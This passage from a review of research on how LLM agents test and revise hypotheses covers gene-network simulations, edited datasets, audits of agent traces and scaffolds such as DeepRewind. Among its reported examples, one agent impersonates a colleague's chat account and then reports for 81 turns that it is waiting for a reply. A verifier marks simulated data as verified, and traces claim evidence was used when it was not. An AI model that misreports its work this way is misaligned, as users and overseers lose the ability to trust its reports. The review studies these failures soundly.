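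The agents chose tests poorly, but this did limited harm because useful tests were common. In the 43 systems where an experiment could rule out at least one rival fault, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating tests, compared with 19.2% for random choices. In 91% of runs, the agents had met discriminating evidence before the diagnosis, usually with many experiments still to come, yet accuracy in those runs was only 0.30. Finding such evidence took no skill, since 15 random tests would include a discriminating one about 96% of the time. The 91% is also a generous count of runs with enough evidence, because systems with rival faults had 2.3 rivals on average and one test may rule out only one.

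### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

In one run, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each time, the readout was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, diagnosed G008 anyway, and then repaired the system. The wrong diagnosis was partly excusable, because none of the agent's earlier single-gene tests separated the two faults by the 0.10 that the researchers required. After the diagnosis, an experiment gave a clear result, with a readout of 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008.

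Nobody had told the agent about the 0.79. Without that number, the agent had no reason to see the measured 0.60 as a discrepancy. After finding evidence, an agent therefore has to work out what its hypothesis predicts before it can revise a belief.

Gogleva and colleagues isolated this step with a series of questions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a model saw two possible faults, the readout each predicted and the observed result. When the result was informative, every model chose the right fault at least 97% of the time. The models also almost always revised a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it, though DeepSeek V3 gave up a supported one in about a quarter of cases. They were much worse at recognising an uninformative result. When the two faults predicted practically the same readout, models said the result was undecided in only 30% to 53% of cases, and otherwise mostly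 chose one of the faults.

In the harder probes, the models read the complete record of an earlier run up to its diagnosis. All but one of the 43 records came from Opus 4.6, and the median record contained 22 experiments. One version of the probe listed two possible faults and the readouts expected from each in every experiment. Another listed the faults without the expected readouts. In a third, the models were asked only what the fault was. The last column shows how often each model had found the fault in its own runs on these systems.

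| Model | Two faults, with predictions | Two faults, no predictions | Open question | Own run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

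When the models were given the predictions, their accuracy was 0.88 to 1.00, so they could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion. When they had to derive the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, where random guessing would score 0.50. The drop was nearly the same with records written by Qwen 3.5. An agent that can't work out what its hypothesis predicts will keep a wrong hypothesis, however readily it revises its hypotheses in general.

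It's less clear that a better reasoner could have derived the predictions. The researchers calculated them from the hidden wiring, which the agents never saw, and different wirings can fit the same 22 results. The models also had only 1,024 tokens for each answer, which is not much for working out a network. Oddly, Qwen did better when it had to name the fault unaided than when it had to choose between two.

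Faults in signals test agents more fairly, because predicting their effects requires no knowledge of the wiring. If a signal is permanently on, switching it on should change nothing. Eight systems had such a fault. Agents ran this test in 36 of 56 runs, but only one run earned any credit for its diagnosis, and that was half credit for naming the right signal with the wrong kind of fault. Switching on a signal that barely affects the readouts would give the same result, so the test isn't conclusive, but it should at least have made the signal a leading suspect.

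The last two columns of the table also show that gathering evidence still matters. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.09 in its own runs to 0.37 when it read the records, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.16 to 0.51. Some of the improvement may come from answering a single question instead of managing a whole investigation, but the weaker models had probably also collected worse evidence.

McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, tested 12 models on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. For up to ten turns, the agent saw the sensor readings, guessed the fault and learned whether it was right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on its first guess 61.1% of the time. On average, models needed 1.5 turns to identify a failed heating element but 4.2 for mineral scale in the water circuit. To recognise scale, a model has to reason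 that scale increases resistance, which reduces the flow and leaves less coffee in the cup.

Nemotron 30B took 6.8 turns on average, while guessing at random without repeats would take five. All three Nemotron models ran out of turns much less often when the prompt listed the guesses already tried and those remaining.

### Testing the true cause in both directions

In the gene systems, agents that had pushed the faulty component both up and down before the diagnosis were right 71% of the time. Agents that had pushed it in only one direction were right 4% of the time, and those that had never touched it were never right. The order was the same for all seven models.

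Testing the second direction plausibly helps because, if a gene is stuck high, raising its activity further should do little, while blocking it should change the readouts. An agent can work this out without knowing the wiring. But the comparison doesn't show that two-way testing causes correct diagnoses, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. Faults in signals also lower the one-direction figure, because agents can't push signals down, but leaving these faults out would raise it only to about 6%.

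CausalSweep, a program that systematically blocks and boosts genes and is given the form of the simulation's equations, diagnosed only 10% of the medium systems. This counts against the simple explanation that testing genes in both directions leads to correct diagnoses. A proper test would assign some agents to both block and boost each suspected gene and let others choose their own experiments.

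### Real data with the evidence removed or reversed

The invented gene names prevented models from answering from prior knowledge, which they may be able to do with real data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether agents' answers depend on the data at all. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies, and edited the data behind each. One version removed the evidence for the correct answer, and another reversed it so the data supported a different option. They recomputed a statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked, and they didn't tell the agents about the edits.

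One question asks which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. In one test, the researchers removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. In another, they reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. When PECAM1 was deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing and still chose it as "the only option left".

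Zhang and Li's main score, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), combines an agent's answers to three versions of a question:

$$\text{EGA}=\Pr\big[a(E)=c^{*}\ \text{and}\ \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \text{or flag}\big)\ \text{and}\ a(E_r)=c'\big]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's answer, $E$ is the original data, $E_w$ is the data with the evidence withdrawn, and $E_r$ is the reversed data. The correct option is $c^{*}$, and $c'$ is the option the reversed data support. "Flag" means the agent reported that the withdrawn data didn't support an answer. On the tendon question, all 16 runs were right with the original data. Five switched to PAX7 when given the reversed data, but only three of those had also flagged the missing evidence, so the score was 3 out of 16.

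| Model | Right with original data | Right with no data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy and 41% EGA. They had answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data, so the files added only 12 percentage points. Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest EGA, partly because when the evidence was gone, it often changed its answer without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the score, which requires agents to say that evidence is missing, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

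The withdrawn-evidence condition is open to objection because the agents had to pick an option, and choosing PECAM1 by elimination is sound if the file still shows that the other three genes don't mark endothelial cells. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with intact data. So the forced choice accounts for many of the unchanged answers, but it doesn't explain the results with reversed files, where the data supported one of the options.

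To test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed (94% to 91%). The agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data well enough. Unlike in the simulated gene systems, the prediction here is easy, since a marker for endothelial cells should be most active in endothelial cells. The difficulty was deciding how much weight to give the result. Replacing gene names with codes changes that weight even for a rational agent, because a file in which PAX7 behaves like PECAM1 looks suspicious and codes hide the mismatch. The rise to 93% shows that prior knowledge mattered, but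 not that the agents had given it too much weight.

### When it is reasonable to keep the answer

Suppose one file in 100 contains an error that would produce the reversed pattern, and an agent is 99.9% sure that PECAM1 is the marker. If PAX7 were the marker, the file would be certain to show that pattern. By Bayes' rule, the agent should still be 91% sure of PECAM1 after seeing the file. If it had started at 95%, it should drop to 16% and change its answer. Strong prior knowledge can therefore justify keeping an answer after one reversed dataset, but not after many. A second, independent file with the same pattern would lower the first agent's confidence to 9%.

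The right answer also depends on how the question is worded. A researcher who asks which gene a published study used wants PECAM1, even if the file is corrupt, while one who asks what this file shows wants PAX7.

Some results suggest that the agents weren't weighing the evidence this carefully. Reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, give little reason to suspect an error, but agents followed them in only 67% of runs, compared with 61% overall. They followed reversals about as often on questions they could answer without data (62%) as on the others (57%). In most runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict, though they claimed in only 13% of them that the data fully supported the answer.

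In one reversed file, the researchers had moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 rejected the data, explaining that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and used known biology to answer rods. It had described the file correctly, but EGA counts its response as a failure. Zhang and Li object that the agent was suspicious only of the evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

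Their design can't show whether such answers are reasonable, because it establishes what each file supports but not how confident the agent was beforehand or how often it should expect files to be wrong. That error rate matters, as it does with tools. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), none of 13 methods with a fixed approach to conflicts between knowledge and context did well with both right and wrong information. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that earlier studies of such conflicts neither controlled the strength of the prior belief nor had a known right answer when the evidence was noisy. A better design would give agents a known mix of sound and corrupt files, and ask separately what each file shows and what the agent believes.

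An agent's choice of method can show bias more clearly than its final answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The data were identical except for the exposure's label, which was alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. All four agents had rated the alcohol claim as more likely beforehand, so they could reasonably reach different conclusions about the two exposures, but preferring a faulty analysis is harder to defend. In these data the exposure was harmful, and adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure hid much of the harm. Opus 4.8 preferred the analysis with this adjustment in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs.

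An agent might believe that the two exposures call for different methods. To check this, Yang made a second set of data in which the exposure had no effect but the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. In the first set, GLM-5.2 had preferred the faulty analysis more often for the vaccine (72%, against 40% for alcohol). In the second, it preferred the faulty analysis only for alcohol (20%, against 0% for the vaccine), so its choice of method followed the result it expected. Opus never preferred the faulty analysis in the second set, which makes its case less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred it in either set, although a user's wrong guess had often misled that model in Xiao and Yu's searches.

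## Studies of recorded agent runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately changed something, such as a tool result, a user's guess or a data file. Recorded runs show how agents handle their own mistakes in longer and more varied tasks. But researchers didn't set the agent's first hypothesis or control its evidence in these runs, so they have to infer from the trace what the agent believed and whether it used what it found.

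*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest audit, covering more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or building a model of a catalyst's surface. Others require inference, such as identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. The figures on how agents reasoned come from only 626 traces, all from a ReAct scaffold, which has the model write out its thoughts.

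### Turning a trace into a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled these traces in two passes. In the first, it read 20 messages at a time and marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment (an interpretation of a result), commitment and final answer. In the second, it linked these items, for example a hypothesis to its test, a test to the evidence it produced, evidence to any hypothesis it supported or contradicted, and an old hypothesis to its revision.

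The researchers defined patterns in the resulting graph. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no link to a test, and unused evidence is a tool result with no link to anything that follows. A revision after refutation is a change from one hypothesis to another that evidence triggers.

In one trace, Sonnet proposed that an unknown molecule was a certain isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed a signal from only three. Sonnet wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the ester as its answer. In the graph, this appears as a contradicted hypothesis with no revision.

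The agent left evidence unused in 68% of traces and revised a refuted hypothesis in 26%. It ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. These rates differed considerably between models.

| Pattern appears in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradicted hypothesis left unrevised | 23% | 24% | 8% |
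| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Some figures in the text of the paper's appendix conflict with those in the table. For example, the text reports revision after refutation in only 4% of Sonnet's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's. Only the table's figures fit the overall rates.

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Every tool result is labelled as evidence, including lists of files, so longer runs have more chances to count. Sonnet made the most tool calls and had the highest rate of unused evidence, even though it performed best. The rate was also higher in the procedural tasks (82%) than in those that required inference (60%), perhaps because procedures produce more routine output that needs no interpretation.

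The 26% figure is also not a correction rate, because the other 74% of traces include runs in which the first hypothesis was right or no evidence contradicted it. The third row of the table measures failed belief revision most directly. In about a quarter of their traces, Sonnet and GPT-4o did not revise a hypothesis that the evidence had contradicted.

### A new plan with the old belief

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) follows a single error through each of 95 failed runs. The runs come from two public collections and mostly show teams of agents answering research questions. Claude read each run and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against it, and how the agents responded.

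In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error was introduced a median of 18% through the run. Counter-evidence appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

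An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. In one of the systems, a lead agent kept a progress log and could detect loops. It usually chose a new action but kept the mistaken belief, and the team ended up in a similar loop.

In another case from the same paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If a loop detector had forced it to replan, the agent could have sent increasingly urgent reminders while still believing that Alex had received the question. To find the error, it had to check who had received the first message, which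 the chat had already shown.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested how much a bad history hurts an agent's performance. They started new runs with steps copied from old ones and repeated the tool calls, so that the agent continued from a real intermediate state. When new runs started with nearly all the steps of a failed run, the success rate fell to 12% or less in the spectra and metal-identification tasks, but stayed at 40% or more when the task was to build a machine-learning model. Wrong reasoning in the history may have misled the agents, but in the metal task the repeated steps also used up part of a limited sample, which left less for new tests.

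### How the choice of runs shapes correction rates

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results. The study had people and models play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids in which players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. In 119 successful runs, models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them (76%). Tentative guesses weren't counted, and a correction counted only if it replaced the same wrong belief.

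Neither study estimates how often agents correct wrong beliefs in general, because each looked at runs with only one outcome. Suppose an agent forms one wrong belief per run and corrects it half the time. It succeeds in 80% of the runs where it makes the correction and 20% of those where it doesn't. Among successful runs, the share with a correction is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.80$$

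Among failed runs, the share is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=0.20$$

This agent would appear to correct most of its errors in a study of only successful runs, but few in a study of only failed runs.

In the study of 95 failures, the recording rule strengthens this effect. Claude recorded only errors whose consequences reached the failure, so it would rarely record an error that the agents had fully corrected. This rule largely explains the absence of successful responses. The agents did correct some errors that were not recorded. In 11 runs, the recorded error came later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, and in most of these runs the agents had corrected the earlier mistake but then failed because of another one.

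Selection also affects the count of runs in which agents acted on counter-evidence (7 of 68), because some runs in which they used it well would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. In addition, about 16 of the failed runs were cut short, typically after a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold supplied a final answer that no agent had written. The agents in those runs had no chance to correct their work later.

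In the ARC-AGI-3 study, selecting successful runs probably affected the results less than it might seem. For two of the three scaffolds, 69 of 75 runs succeeded, so adding the six failures could hardly change the result. The third scaffold, however, contributed 50 runs chosen because they had succeeded. The high correction rate also reflects favourable conditions. The models were recent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the games show the result of every move, and the scaffolds' features included visual memory, executable models of the rules and explicit hypothesis testing. The models won without ever correcting the other 142 wrong conclusions, so some wrong beliefs did no lasting harm. People corrected 11 of 15 wrong conclusions in their own successful games, a similar rate but from very few cases.

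In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds, from a first visit to long-term treatment. Of the 323 runs whose first diagnosis was not fully correct, 111 (34%) had a fully correct one by the last round. Of the 307 that began with a correct diagnosis, 156 (51%) no longer had one by then.

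The models varied a lot in how often they corrected their first diagnoses, though the number of cases for each is small. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or incomplete first diagnoses, Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

Braitsch and colleagues interpret the pattern as anchoring, in which a first impression has too much influence on later judgements. But the required answer became more specific in each round, and the analysis counted partly correct diagnoses as incorrect. In one case, models first diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder and later changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia. Both diagnoses were correct at the time, but the models left out details of the leukaemia's genetic type and risk group, so 26 of 29 correct first diagnoses counted as having deteriorated. These models had revised their hypothesis in the right direction but stopped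 at too general an answer.

### Searches that end too early

Agents can also fail because they never obtain the evidence they need. In the clinical study, models could request one test result or other item at a time. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they often asked for one or two items before giving a diagnosis. As a result, they often missed the genetic results needed for a specific enough diagnosis. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). The correlation doesn't show that asking for more would have helped, because stronger models may ask better questions and also interpret the answers better.

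*DistDebug-Bench* tests a similar skill on 120 real bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agent gets a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to name the faulty blocks of code. Of 13 models tested in the same scaffold, GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 72.6% of the blocks. It found the right file in 86.1% of cases.

Among bugs without a usable record of where the program crashed, Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks when the bug report named a faulty function, but only 65.6% when it named neither the function nor the file. An agent with no direct pointer has to choose its own search terms, and can miss the answer as a result. In one case, successful and failed runs both opened the log that contained the decisive error message. The successful runs searched it for the word "Exception", while the failed runs read particular lines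 or searched for messages about how the computers elect a leader, and found other, temporary errors.

The researchers call this narrowing of the search tunnel vision, and tried to measure how often agents escape it. In 124 runs, they compared the first two source files an agent opened with the files it finally blamed. The final diagnosis lay outside those two files in only 26 runs (21%). Nine of those 26 runs succeeded, compared with 71 of the 98 runs in which the agent blamed one of the first two files.

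Agents probably move on from their first files more often when a bug is hard, which would lower the success rate of those runs, so the result doesn't show that agents should stick with their first files. The measure also counts an agent that opened the right file first as having failed to recover, and it misses an agent that changes its explanation without changing files. Of the 124 runs, 103 used a scaffold that the main evaluation paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and the older o4-mini, so the result is weak evidence about Astra.

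### How much depends on the model and how much on the scaffold

If agents neglect evidence because of the scaffold, developers can fix the problem with better software around the model. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the cause lies mainly in the model. They first measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate sets of questions. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, the model answers correctly with probability

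$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities to predict success in the agent tasks, together with the domain, the scope of the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this statistical model explained, the domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

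These shares depend on what the researchers compared. The three models differed greatly in strength, while the two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Neither had a separate planner, a verifier or long-term memory. The 1.5% therefore measures how much the choice between these two formats mattered on average.

An average can also hide large effects on individual LLMs. The statistical model assumes that switching scaffolds shifts the odds of success equally for all three LLMs. If a switch raised one LLM's success rate from 20% to 80% and lowered another's from 80% to 20%, the average effect would be zero. The actual results include some large differences for one LLM.

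| Task (narrowest version) | Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | Sonnet 4.5, tool calling | GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct | GPT-OSS-120B, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure from spectra | 42% | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| Hidden circuit | 73% | 73% | 20% | 47% |
| Planning a chemical synthesis | 85% | 88% | 5% | 78% |
| Catalyst surface | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Machine-learning model | 73% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

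GPT-OSS-120B went from never building the catalyst surface to always building it. Formatting probably explains much of the change, because 41% of this model's traces contained malformed responses, and missing tags were a common fault under ReAct. Formatting has little to do with how the model weighs evidence, but the result shows that a scaffold can determine whether a capable model succeeds.

Other recorded runs also suggest that the scaffold affects performance. In *DistDebug-Bench*, GPT-5.2-Codex found 59.5% of the faulty blocks with one scaffold and 49.9% with another. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, GPT-6 Astra completed 12 games with the standard interface and all 25 with one that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison didn't control how much computation each setup used, so it can't isolate the scaffold's effect.

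In the spectra, metal and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when Ríos-García and colleagues gave them nearly all the steps from an earlier successful run. This supports the claim that the models lacked skills the tasks required. It doesn't show what a scaffold could achieve by requiring the model to test and revise its own hypotheses, because the copied steps didn't require this.

### Runs that settle on the same course

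Premature commitment is hard to identify in a single trace, because an agent that stops considering alternatives may simply have found the answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of it inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. For each question, they compared the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of every pair of runs at the same step and averaged the results:

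$$\text{similarity}=\operatorname{average}_{i<j}\,\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

A value near 1 means that the runs are in nearly the same internal state. The ten runs tended to vary less in length when similarity was high at the fourth step (a correlation of −0.35). The same relation appeared in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions. When the researchers combined such measurements from only three unfinished runs per question, they could usually tell the questions with the most stable behaviour from those with the least.

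Much of this arises because runs that retrieve similar documents have similar input text, so they tend to reach similar states and take similar actions. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. The relation between hidden states and stability was also absent on the hard questions.

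Stable runs could still be wrong. Average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions that the model usually answered correctly and 0.93 on 21 questions where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The measure therefore can't show whether a commitment was premature. To show that, researchers would have to find evidence that should have changed the agent's course but didn't.

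The researchers also told the model, after its third step, to commit to a strategy. This reduced variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, but brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither.

### How reliable the labels are

All of these studies except the hidden-state study used language models for at least some of their labels or scores, and the human checks were often limited. In the 25,000-run audit, three experts reviewed Claude's labels in 25 traces. They agreed with Claude on 95.7% of the labels and links and with one another on 92.6%. Both figures are high partly because the reviewers accepted nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.07 between the experts, although kappa is known to be misleading when almost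 all the answers are the same.

A more serious problem is that evidence counts as unused when a link is missing, and approving the links Claude drew does little to show whether it missed any. Claude was told to omit any link it was unsure about. It also read the trace in short overlapping windows, so it could miss cases where the agent used a result much later. Both would make the 68% too high.

No figures are available on human agreement with the records of the 95 failures. The closest check is a comparison with the steps that human annotators had marked as decisive in 88 of the runs. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs, and earlier than theirs in 37 runs. Some difference is reasonable, since the humans were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and Claude was looking for the first relevant error. But the figure that places the error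 18% of the way through a run depends on which definition is used.

In the ARC-AGI-3 study, GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the labels and was also one of the models that played the games. Researchers approved 97 of 100 labels for when a player had recognised a rule, but they report no such check for the 593 errors and 451 corrections. The clinical study has the strongest human comparison, with automated scores that agreed well with a blood-cancer specialist's on 1,007 items. In *DistDebug-Bench*, three people labelled the faulty code for each bug, but the study measured recovery only by which files an agent opened.

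The age of the models and data also limits these results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the two collections behind the 95 failures came out in 2025. The newest models in the clinical study, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are several versions old. Newer models tended to do better in that study, and the high correction rate in ARC-AGI-3 comes from more recent models. However, the tasks are too different to show how much belief revision has improved.

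### What a written trace can show

Even perfect labels would describe only what the agent wrote and did, and an agent can write that it is using evidence when it isn't. In one of the audit's examples of unused evidence, a tool gave Sonnet a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one. Sonnet wrote that it was looking back at the list, but then simulated a molecule that can't have been on the list because it had a different chemical formula.

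An agent can also correct a belief without saying so. One of the audit's examples of a belief that never changed is a GPT-4o run in which the agent mistook a folder for a file. The labels show no revision, but a later command used the path of a file inside that folder, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake.

A model can also write good reasoning without investigating fully. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 4.6 rated reasoning traces from 17 models, and 91% met the threshold for high-quality reasoning. It found errors such as anchoring or ending the search too soon in only 9% of the traces, although the models' average accuracy was 56%. Part of the gap arises because the rating judged each step by the information available to the model at that point and left incomplete investigations to a separate analysis. A model could therefore reason well from the results it had and still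 be wrong because it hadn't requested the others.

In the public ARC-AGI-3 records, GPT-6 Astra showed that it had recognised 77.5% of the rules it could have met when it used the standard interface, but only 41.2% when it used the interface that let it finish every game. It can hardly have understood less in the more successful runs, so the records of those runs must have left out much of what it knew. To find out whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence, researchers therefore have to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes, as Zhang and Li did with their edited gene data.

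## Tests of methods meant to make agents revise

An agent may never state what it believes, build on a conclusion it reached too early, consider only one cause, accept a hypothesis after weak tests, or repeat a tool call that has just failed. Researchers have designed remedies for each of these failures. However, a remedy can make an agent's record tidier without making its answers more accurate, and one that adds model calls may improve results only because it uses more computing. Prompts and training that encourage agents to run tests that could refute their hypotheses often helped in number games. Several newer methods build testing or revision into the scaffold. The two simple scaffolds in the large audit of recorded runs did not, and the choice between them mattered little on average.

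### Recording each belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that stores each hypothesis with a probability. The agent sets the starting probability and can change it only by attaching evidence, such as a simulation result, and giving a reason. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also shelve, refine or merge hypotheses. The protocol records every change in a log that nobody can overwrite.

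In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 looked for the rule that decides how metal atoms arrange themselves in a family of simulated crystals. It assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the atoms' electrons, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18. A reader can follow both refutations in the log, which would be hard in an ordinary trace.

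The program enforces the thresholds, but the agent chooses each probability and certifies its own evidence as trustworthy. If the agent misjudges what a result implies, as agents often did in the simulated gene systems, the log will record the mistake in detail.

For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi gave a planning agent the same model, goal and research tools, and ran each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. The agent with the protocol went directly from evidence to a belief update 78% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how updates were counted. Each call to the protocol's evidence tool that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so GPT-5.5 had to identify updates in its text. The result therefore shows that the planning agent didn't state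 any updates, but it may still have revised its beliefs. Because the study doesn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions, it provides evidence that the protocol produces a better record but doesn't show that it leads to better answers.

Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that these hypotheses either deserved their high probabilities or escaped severe tests. Many were probably merged hypotheses, which started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones. A high starting probability can be reasonable for a merged hypothesis, since it combines ideas that already have evidence. But the average merged hypothesis was already above the threshold for support when the agent proposed it.

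Probability theory offers a check on such a record. A consistent reasoner can't expect new evidence to raise its belief on average, because it would already have raised that belief. Suppose hypotheses start at 0.75 and end at either 0.95 or 0.15. If 0.75 is the right starting probability, three quarters should end at 0.95 and one quarter at 0.15, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75. If none ends at 0.15, the starting probabilities were too low, the tests were too lenient, or there were too few cases to tell. To find out, researchers could give the agent a false hypothesis with enough misleading support to start at 0.8, and see whether its tests lower the probability.

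### Blocking and undoing early conclusions

A wrong conclusion does more damage once other work depends on it. Suppose the agent in the online shop concludes that the cache is at fault, drafts a report saying so and plans to shorten the storage time. If it then finds the cache empty, it should withdraw the conclusion, the draft and the plan, but keep the price it read from the main database.

DeepRewind, which Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) describe in *DEEPREWIND*, automates this for agents that search the web and write reports. It keeps a graph that links sources and evidence to the claims, plans and draft passages that rely on them. The idea goes back to the truth-maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew assumptions that led to contradictions. DeepRewind also tries to predict, before the agent accepts a conclusion, how hard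 it would be to undo. GPT-4o predicts how accepting it would change the graph, and the program calculates

$$\text{risk}=\frac{\kappa+\lambda+\gamma}{3}\,(1-c)$$

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. $\kappa$ is how far the conclusion would narrow the set of competing hypotheses, $\lambda$ is the share of evidence that contradicts it, $\gamma$ is the effort of redoing the work that depends on it, and $c$ is the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction. The program blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35 or if the evidence is closely divided. If strong counter-evidence later lowers an accepted conclusion's belief score below 0.5, the program retracts the conclusion and marks the affected drafts and plans as out of date, but keeps findings that have independent support.

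The formula relies heavily on the forecast $c$. When $c$ is 0.65 or more, the risk can't exceed 0.35, so any conclusion passes unless its evidence is closely divided, however much depends on it. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check these forecasts directly, because the benchmarks have no correct values for them.

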